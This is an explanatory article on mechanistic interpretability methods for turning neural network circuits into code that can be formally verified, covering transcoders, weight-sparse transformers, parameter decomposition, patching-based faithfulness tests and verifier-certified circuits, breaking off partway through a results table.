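# Turning neural network circuits into readable code that can be formally verified

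## What it means to turn a trained network into checkable code

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies what procedure a trained neural network carries out. A network's designers choose the arithmetic it performs, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the training data. Anyone with the weights can follow every multiplication, but the weights come without any description of what each part is for. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

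Some researchers want to write out the procedure a trained network uses as an ordinary program, then prove statements about that program by formal verification. Engineers already apply this machine-checked reasoning to chip designs and critical software. A proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody thought to test. But the proof is about the program, so it applies to the network only as far as the two agree.

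### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to that vector. Each token position has a running total, called the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from this total and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token that might come next.

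Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token position to another. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately, passing the vector through a bank of simple units called neurons. For an attention head, the output at position i is

`output_i = W_O · W_V · (sum over j of A_ij · x_j)`

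where x_j is the stream vector at position j and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what information the head copies and where in the stream it puts it. Two further matrices produce the numbers A_ij by comparing the vectors at different positions. The choice of where to copy from is therefore separate from the choice of what to copy, and researchers can study the two independently.

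Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer that has no layers. It multiplies two matrices to produce a table that scores each possible next token for each current token. Such a model can learn nothing more complicated than that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding one attention layer adds tables that record how an earlier token A changes the odds that C follows B. These tiny networks can be turned into tables that a person can look up. They left out MLP layers, with which they reported "much less success", but GPT-3, the large model of that period, alternates attention and MLP blocks through 96 layers.

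### Features, circuits and ablation

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and proposed that the basic unit of a network is the feature. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity, often a single neuron, that responds to a recognisable property of the input. For example, one family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weights that connect them, that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour.

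The curve detectors show how a person can read a circuit from its weights. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron responds when small pieces of curve line up in the right places. Early detectors for the opposite orientation connect to it through negative weights, which suppress it. The researchers used this understanding to set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, without copying the trained values. The result, a small extracted program written in weights instead of code, behaved much like the original circuit.

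Olah and colleagues acknowledged that many smaller weights feeding into the curve detectors had no known role, and that their evidence did not rule out some rare other image that would activate the neurons. A biologist could accept these gaps, but they are unacceptable for a claim about every possible image, because a rare exception may depend on those small weights. Other neurons have no simple description. One in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

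Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation. They remove a component or fix its output at a constant, then run the network again to see whether the behaviour changes. They call it patching when they replace the output with another value, such as one recorded on a different input. If the circuit is right, disabling its parts should destroy the behaviour, and disabling everything else should preserve it. Both tests measure the behaviour only on the inputs the researchers tried.

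### From reverse engineering to proof

The idea of writing a network out as code grew from a comparison with compiled software. A compiler turns source code into a binary, which contains machine instructions without the original names and comments. Reverse engineers try to recover readable code from it. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) called a network's weights "the compiled assembly instructions" and compared pictures of what activates a neuron to variable names. Elhage and colleagues extended the comparison to transformers later that year.

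*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network to a compiled program. The weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, a layer's activations to the computer's memory, and a feature to a variable. Olah also gives a reason for wanting code. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs. Programs also have enormous input spaces, but people can understand them because code is "a non-exponential description of the program's behavior".

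The idea of proof was present from the start. *Zoom In* says that for small enough circuits "statements about their behavior become questions of mathematical reasoning", and expresses the hope that claims about a whole model could be broken down into claims about circuits. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gave an example of the kind of claim he had in mind: "a model will never lie". He noted that machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas a claim containing "never" concerns the worst case. He called his own sketch of how to establish such claims vague and highly speculative.

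In September of that year, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made verified code the goal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that neural networks owe their success to how well they learn. Training can follow a smooth slope towards better weights, which is not possible when searching through all possible Python programs. Once training has found a good algorithm, they said, the network is only one of many ways to run it. Interpretability tools could then turn what the network had learned into "verified code" that could replace the network.

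They predicted that the exchange would cause no loss of performance, but offered little support beyond the observation that older methods beat neural networks on some basic tasks. They wanted to extract code first because they considered the insides of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification, but the same mess makes extraction difficult. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, automated the conversion for small networks on simple tasks. Researchers still disagree about whether proofs of this kind could ever guarantee safety.

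Interpretability of large models also advanced over the same period. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Two of the main company teams have since moved away from complete reverse engineering. At Google DeepMind, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a pivot to problems that bear more directly on safety. At Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift, towards work likely to help within 18 months. Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence of tangled neurons, and that most neurons are legible.

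### Testing, exhaustive checking and proof

A five-line program can show what a proof adds to testing. The program below should add two brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and cap the result at 255.

```python
def capped_sum(a, b):
    s = a + b
    if s > 256:
        s = 255
    return s
```

The 256 in the third line should be 255. The program goes wrong only when the two values add up to exactly 256, when it returns 256. That happens for 255 of the 65,536 possible pairs, or about 0.4%. A tester who tries 100 random pairs will miss the error about two times in three.

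Checking all 65,536 pairs finds the mistake at once, and for a range this small an exhaustive check is as good as a proof. But exhaustive checking quickly becomes impossible as the inputs grow. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, and about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000.

A proof works from the code instead of the list of inputs. With the third line corrected, there are two cases. If a + b is greater than 255, the program returns 255. Otherwise it returns a + b, which is at most 255 and cannot be negative because neither a nor b is. So the result lies between 0 and 255 for every pair of non-negative whole numbers, however large. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, can do this reasoning automatically. It searches for non-negative a and b that make the result exceed 255.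 It finds a counterexample for the faulty version, such as 1 and 255, and reports that none exists for the corrected version.

The proof shows only that the program meets its specification. A program that always returns 0 also stays between 0 and 255, so a useful specification would have to require that the result equal the smaller of a + b and 255. The claim also depends on the declared domain, the set of inputs it covers. If a can be −5 and b is 2, the corrected program returns −3, which is below 0.

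Larger programs need more elaborate tools. In the language Dafny, which Tegmark and Omohundro give as an example, programmers write the specification next to the code, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it, sometimes using hints. Finding a proof can be very hard, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Checking a proof is easy, and the checker for the MetaMath proof system takes about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro are therefore willing to let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker.

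### Four links between a network and a proof

Suppose someone has trained a small network to compute the capped sum and wants a guarantee that its output never exceeds 255. Getting from the network to a proof takes four steps, and each can fail in a different way.

Researchers describe the network's activity in terms of features. For example, activity along one direction might grow with a + b, and activity along another might appear only when the sum exceeds 255. The features have to capture everything in the activity that affects the output. The part they miss is the reconstruction error, which can be small on average but still change the output on a few inputs.

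To get from features to a circuit, the researchers keep the features and connections that seem to produce the behaviour and drop the others. For a guarantee, the dropped parts must make no difference, or a difference of known size, on any input in the declared domain. A sample of 100 ablation runs would probably miss a component that is active only when the sum is exactly 256, and that component could still break the cap.

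Turning a circuit into a program replaces continuous arithmetic with whole numbers and if-statements. Michaud and colleagues describe a network as "fuzzy and continuous" and the matching program as "precise and discrete", so the conversion has to involve rounding. The network may produce 254.8 where the program returns 255, and this difference needs a limit that holds on every input.

Proving a property of the program is ordinary formal verification, and the logic is as reliable here as it is for any other software. However, the specification may not match what people intended, or the domain covered by the proof may leave out inputs the network will receive in use.

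An upper bound proved for the program also gives one for the network if their outputs are close on every input. Let N(x) be the network's output and P(x) the program's. If, for every x in the domain, P(x) is at most 255 and N(x) differs from P(x) by at most ε, then N(x) is at most 255 + ε. Tests showing only that N and P differ by ε on average don't bound the network's output on an untested input. The same reasoning applies to a model that picks the token with the highest score. If every score in the program is within ε of the network's, and the program's top score leads by more than 2ε, the network picks the same token.

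That calculation doesn't involve features or circuits, so a researcher who guessed the program and then proved that it stays within ε of the network could skip them. They help in finding a good program and in breaking the comparison into pieces small enough to handle. Tegmark and Omohundro propose avoiding the comparison by running the program instead of the network. The proof then applies directly to the system in use, and a poor match with the network reduces performance but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

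### Readable code and checkable code

Readability and verifiability are different properties, and a translation of a network into code can have either without the other. Michaud and colleagues mention them together when they call an extracted program "more interpretable, precise, and verifiable" than the network.

It is easy to convert any network exactly into code by writing out its multiplications and additions in order, with every weight as a constant. A verifier can in principle reason about this code, but the code is no easier to understand than the weights. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly notes that converting a binary into assembly code is easy, and that the hard part is understanding the assembly.

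A readable description can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. "It adds the two numbers" is a clear summary of the capped sum, but it is false for nearly half the pairs (32,640 of 65,536). In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah describes how a researcher looking for a dog-head detector in an image network may seem to find one a layer too early. At that layer the network has detected only snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very well, so the label is sensible but misdescribes what the layer computes.

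The person who writes a specification usually needs readable code, even though the verifier does not. The limit of 255 was easy to state because the output is a number with an agreed meaning. But a rule about what a model does with a home address can refer to the model's internal workings only if someone has found the part that represents addresses. Olah illustrates this with the line of code `y = x + 5`, which means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for.

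## Choosing the units in which to describe the network

Turning a network into code starts with choosing the variables. Neurons could serve as variables because each one produces a single number that a researcher can record, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Researchers have therefore tried learning new features from a network's activity, training networks whose own neurons are easier to interpret, and splitting up the weights instead of the activity.

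### Why neurons are usually poor units

The usual explanation for these mixed neurons is superposition. A network has to represent more properties than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many properties. A layer of n neurons can represent only n properties as perpendicular directions, but far more as nearly perpendicular ones. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few properties are present at once.

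Two neurons can hold three features in this way if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart:

`d1 = (1, 0)    d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)    d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)`

We can estimate a feature's strength by multiplying the two neurons' values by the two entries of its direction, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with 0. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present together, both at strength 1, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features seem half as strong as they are. The first neuron has the value 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for either of the others, so no single label fits it.

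Superposed features change each other's readings, whereas setting one variable in a program does not normally change another. The worst errors come from rare inputs on which many features are active together, and a proof has to cover those inputs too.

If Cammarata is right that most neurons are legible, many of the methods in this section would be unnecessary. So far, the evidence from language models is against this. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) scored neurons and learned features on two automated measures of interpretability, and the learned features did substantially better on both.

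### Learning features from a network's activity

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activity of the one they want to understand. It converts an activity vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

`f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b)`

`x̂ = W_dec · f + c`

`loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of all f_i)`

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The first part of the loss penalises the reconstruction error, the difference between x and its rebuilt version x̂. The second part penalises activity in the features, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training usually keeps these columns at a fixed length, since shrinking f and enlarging W_dec could otherwise lower the penalty.

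An autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how the next layer uses it. A transcoder is closer to code. It predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons. Each feature follows a simple rule: it becomes active if a weighted sum of the input passes a threshold.

At Anthropic, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If y is an MLP layer's true output and ŷ the transcoder's prediction, the loss is

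`loss = (sum over layers of |y − ŷ|²) + λ · (sum over features of tanh(k · |w_i| · a_i))`

where a_i is a feature's strength, |w_i| is the size of its output weights and k is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one, and the penalty comes close to counting active features.

The team trained transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. On average, 88 features were active per token in the research model, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 235 features and 21.7%.

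To see how those errors affect the output, the researchers replaced every MLP layer of the small model with transcoder features and left the attention layers unchanged. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, they had selected prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure does not describe ordinary text. Even so, it is far below a match on every input, which would let a proof about one model apply to the other.

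### How attribution graphs link features

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a version of the replacement model that reproduces the original output exactly. They add each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position copies from every other, and the divisors that keep the network's vectors at a steady size. With all of this fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

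`edge from s to t = a_s · w_st`

Here a_s is the strength of feature s on this prompt, and w_st sums over all the direct routes from s to t. The threshold of t applies to the sum of the edges entering t. An attribution graph shows these features and edges, along with the input tokens and possible outputs.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three paths, one each from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", run through features that promote the word's first letter and meet in features that promote "DAG". Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

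The added constants guarantee an exact match on the prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences compounded with each further layer.

The constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed other nodes but have no inputs of their own. In a program, each would be a number copied from one run of the network, and the next prompt would need a different number. Sometimes error nodes hide all of the computation of interest. When the researchers gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused.

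Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that attention went there because the word before it was "Aunt". That missing step is the whole program, which finds the previous occurrence of the current word and returns the word that followed it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces answer B to a feature on the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

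In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Haiku and reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, one prompt at a time, whereas a program has to cover many prompts at once. Features can also be too narrow to serve as variables. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to produce even narrower features.

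### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a network that had little opportunity to become tangled, rather than untangling an ordinary one. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are non-zero, and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each neuron then has so few connections that it is hard for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

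Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data. An optimiser then searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed the task to a chosen standard. They measured circuit size in edges, the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes. At the same task loss, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted text equally well.

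Their smallest example decides how to close a string. After code such as `print("hello`, the model must choose between `")` and `')`. The opening bracket and quote form a single token, `("` or `('`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. At the opening token, two neurons in the first MLP layer produce two signals. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
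2. A later attention head uses the first signal to decide where to copy from and the second as the content to copy.
3. At the end of the string, the head's own side of the comparison is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the signal for its type.
4. A positive copy raises the score of `")`, and a negative copy raises the score of `')`.

A programmer could write this as:

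```python
def closing_token(tokens):
    for t in tokens:
        if t == '("':
            return '")'
        if t == "('":
            return "')"
```

The function is a fair summary when the text contains one opening quote. If the text contains one of each kind, the function uses the first, whereas an attention head takes a weighted average of the two. This task uses 9 of the 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the network. A claim about arbitrary Python code would also have to account for the other 32.

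Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second applies a threshold to the average. Gao and colleagues predicted from this design that a long list would dilute the signal, and the full model did close long nested lists with a single bracket. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by placing an unmatched `[` in an earlier comment. Someone writing a specification could use the circuit to identify which inputs to exclude from the declared domain.

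Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest on solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models will never match the best dense ones, and have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

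The researchers also tried to apply the method to existing networks by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activity between the two. Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model and sending the change across a bridge made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quote. This shows that the two models share some structure, but the researchers call the result preliminary.

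### Small circuits that the network may not use

Gao and colleagues confirmed that removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, but they acknowledged that their circuits are not fully faithful. Replacing a node with its average value is an easier test to pass than replacing it with its values on other inputs. The harder test would show whether the node is irrelevant.

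In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained new sparse models on simple English stories and repeated the pruning. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. However, several experiments suggested that the original networks did not work as the circuits implied.

One test used a nonsense task in which the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned such a rule. The real version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. The search had apparently built a new mechanism from available parts. In other circuits, nodes changed their meaning after pruning. For example, one attention head attended strongly to the name in the full network but equally to every token in the pruned one.

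A further experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the pruning data the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced circuits that met the required standard, but many of these circuits failed almost completely on same-gender sentences. Code translated from one of them would have been readable and accurate on the test data, but it would have misdescribed how the network chooses the pronoun.

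One cause may be the network's normalisation step, which rescales the final vector to a standard size. Pruning shrinks the vector, so the rescaling magnifies the small contribution that is left. Freezing the scale made circuits larger. It improved their performance on same-gender sentences in one model and worsened it in another.

These experiments mostly set removed nodes to zero. Using averages, as OpenAI did, might have given more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training, and a different way of selecting circuits could still favour sparse networks. Unsurprisingly, a large network contains parts that someone can assemble into an unrelated mechanism, so a circuit's small size and good task performance are not enough to show that the network uses it.

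### Splitting the weights

Features describe a network's activations, but Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that studying activations does not explain the computations that produced them. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the weights, which determine how the network computes, into simple pieces.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the two versions from that year. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition trains a set of pieces that add up to the original network and keeps only the most influential ones active on each example. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition uses simpler pieces and learns to predict which of them each input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, and applied it to a complete language model. Each weight matrix W becomes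 a sum:

`W = (sum over c of u_c · v_cᵀ) + Δ`

Piece c measures how far the input points along the direction v_c and adds a proportional amount along u_c. The remainder Δ is whatever the pieces don't capture, and training keeps it small.

A second network assigns each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. The researchers then multiply the piece by a number m anywhere between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while a piece with importance 0 may stay intact, shrink by any amount or disappear. The output should remain close to the original for every permitted combination of multipliers. There are too many combinations to try, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimiser selects to change the output most. Other loss terms keep the number of important pieces low and discourage pieces that matter on too many inputs.

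Checking every combination of removals addresses the weakness of ordinary pruning. Suppose one piece raises a word's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a search that removes everything unneeded at once would discard both. Removing either one alone changes the score, which shows that the network uses it.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much this matters on the phrase "The princess lost". Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Pruning without the optimiser's attacks left six pieces, which formed a neat explanation and raised the probability to 0.895. But an attack that changed only the supposedly irrelevant pieces pushed it below 0.0005. Pruning with attacks kept 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The larger graph describes the network better but is a much worse starting point for a short program.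 They believe the same problem affects much of the published work on circuits. Their results support the criticism of OpenAI's pruning with evidence from a different model and method.

Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and appears to be the largest anyone has decomposed this way. The later *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* still uses it. The decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use, of which about 205 matter at each token. When the researchers gave the method more pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders kept dividing their features more finely. The method also covers attention. One pair of pieces directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, a pattern only partly visible in any single head.

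The decomposition still matches the original model only loosely. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The decomposition withstands a 20-step attack fairly well, but a 320-step attack makes the output unrecognizable. The researchers nevertheless call the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models in the narrated announcement on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026).

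### Which units suit code

Learned features are available for much larger networks than the alternatives. Researchers have traced them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and can trace them in open models with the software library *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which its developers tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Features also let a specification refer to something inside the network. But an attribution graph gives the strength of each connection on one prompt, and a program needs rules that apply to every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also studied connections that do not depend on the prompt. They could interpret most of these for two-digit addition, but found them hard to understand in general. Anthropic has since extended its graphs to attention, though Gao and colleagues note that the results are rarely simple because the computation is spread over several heads.

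A weight-sparse network is the easiest kind to turn into code. Its circuits consist of the network's own neurons and weights, so there is no reconstruction error to explain, and a person can check nine edges by hand. The code would need numbers and thresholds as well as true-or-false variables, because some signals are quantities, such as the depth stored by the bracket counter. Someone who wants a proof could calculate how much the remaining connections can affect the output instead of relying on pruning tests, which is more practical when there are few of them. The network must be trained for this purpose, so the method suits a small component with one job better than an existing commercial model.

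Parameter decomposition works on existing networks, and the pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the weights it splits. Its search for the most damaging combination of pieces to remove is closer in spirit to a proof than an average over test prompts. But the search covers ways of removing pieces, while a proof about behaviour has to cover every input in the declared domain. The pieces are also not yet code. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the model's output from their graphs without the model itself, because an edge records how strongly one piece influenced another but not the function that connects them. They have only begun to study how pieces combine inside neurons, which a programmer would need to know to write the if-statements.

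## Extracting a circuit and testing whether it matches the network

Once researchers have chosen their units, they look for the ones that produce a particular behaviour. They collect prompts that elicit the behaviour and choose a metric for it. Then they ablate parts of the network, keep the parts whose removal changes the metric, and run the resulting circuit to see how closely it matches the full network.

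The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that Wang and colleagues found by hand in 2023. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined this circuit using its discoverers' measure, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one:

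`faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's Mary score − circuit's John score) / (network's Mary score − network's John score)`

A circuit that matches the network scores 100%. The original study reported 87%.

Several algorithms now automate the search. One, ACDC, works backwards from the output, ablating each connection in turn and dropping it if the output barely changes. Faster methods estimate the effect of every part at once by comparing two versions of a prompt that have different answers. They multiply the change in each part's activity between the two versions by how sensitive the output measure is to that activity.

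Removing one part at a time can miss backups, which take over only when the main part is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different rankings pick out the backup attention heads in GPT-2's name circuit, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rankings based on ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on what replaced the head's output. A ranking based on ablating heads together scored at least 0.94 with every replacement.

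### What replaces a removed part

The simplest replacement for a part's output is zero, but the part may never output zero in normal use, in which case the rest of the network receives values unlike any in training. Mean patching uses the part's average output over a set of prompts. Resampled patching uses its output on one other prompt, such as the same sentence with three different names.

Zero patching deletes everything a part contributes, while mean and resampled patching delete only what varies between the prompts. Every prompt in the GPT-2 example calls for a name, so a part that signals "a name comes next" can still do so under mean patching but not under zero patching. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero patching if the circuit should include how the model determines that a name comes next, and mean patching if the question is only how it picks between names.

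They showed the consequences in a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because a tool called Tracr compiled it from a program. The program was written in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the connection seems essential, but it seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves the information intact.

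Earlier researchers had tested three discovery algorithms on this model. They used resampling to find the circuit but checked the results against the zero-patching circuit, and all three algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues checked the results against the resampling circuit instead, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

The 87% for GPT-2 also depends heavily on how the circuit is tested. Ablating with resampled activations instead of averages lowered it. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median well above 100%, even though the original researchers had described their circuit in terms of connections. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences, and a proof has to hold for every sentence.

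Patching between paired prompts can also miss part of a circuit. Gao and colleagues found that it missed the part that copies a variable's name, because both prompts in each pair used the same name.

A circuit can also match the network's score without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models with two of the faster methods. When they used attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units, mostly the same parts recurred across examples of a task. But with one of the methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. A program translated from such a circuit for addition might mostly describe computation that the model also uses for other tasks.

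Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but the neurons shared across examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. The circuits also depended more on the method than on the task. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits that shared 23% of their combined parts, while a single method applied to two different tasks produced circuits that shared 56%.

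### Guarantees over a region of inputs

All of these tests use a finite set of prompts and replacement values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead search for circuits that provably stay close to the network on every input in a region. They work with image networks, where a region can contain every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel.

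They call a circuit input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's throughout the region:

`|f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ    for every z in Z`

Here f_G is the full network and f_C is the circuit. Z is the region, which may combine the neighbourhoods of several images, and α is the fixed set of values that replaces the removed parts. A bound of this kind lets a proof about a simplified description carry over to the network.

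They call a circuit patching-robust if it tolerates a whole range of replacement values:

`|f_C(x | rest = α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ    for every α in H(Z)`

Here the circuit runs on a fixed image x, and the condition must hold for each image in a chosen set. H(Z) contains every combination of values that the removed parts take when the full network runs on some image in Z. The condition covers all of these combinations, so there is no need to choose between zeros, averages and samples for the removed parts.

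### How a verifier compares a circuit with its network

A neural network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of an unacceptable output. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves that no input in the range produces such an output or finds one that does. Verifiers normally check a single network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into one larger network that feeds both the same input. They define an unacceptable output as a difference greater than δ between the circuit's output and the full network's.

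Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons:

`N(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.5 · ReLU(x − 0.9)`

The second neuron is active only when x is above 0.9. Suppose the proposed circuit keeps the first neuron and sets the second to zero, so that C(x) = ReLU(x). Tests at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 show no difference between N and C. But the input to the second neuron can be as high as 0.1, so the neuron can add up to 0.05 to the output. A verifier would certify the circuit for δ = 0.1, but for δ = 0.02 it would return a counterexample, such as x = 1.

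N and C must receive the same input x so that the term ReLU(x) cancels in their difference. Bounding them separately would allow a difference as large as 1.05, since N lies between 0 and 1.05 and C between 0 and 1.

In a larger network, the verifier has to track such ranges through many layers. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which encloses each neuron's response between two straight lines and combines the lines layer by layer into bounds on the output. The true output always lies within these bounds, but they are often too loose to prove the property. The program then picks a neuron that could be either on or off and considers the two cases separately. In each case the response is exactly a straight line, which tightens the bounds. The program keeps splitting until it has proved the property, found a counterexample or reached its time limit. In the worst case the number of cases grows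 exponentially. The approach can still handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge.

### Results on four image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and one that guides a taxiing aircraft using runway images (TaxiNet). They started from the full network and tried to remove one unit at a time, working from the output back towards the input and replacing each removed unit with zeros. The units were neurons for the digits and filters, which are small pattern detectors, for the others.

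They ran this search in two ways. The sampling version removed a unit if the circuit stayed within δ of the network on three images. The certified version removed a unit only if the verifier proved the same bound for the whole neighbourhood of those images. They repeated both searches on at least 100 sets of images per network, then used the verifier to check the sampled circuits.

| Network | Units in full network | Units kept, sampled | Units kept, certified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Seconds per certified circuit |
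|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 |
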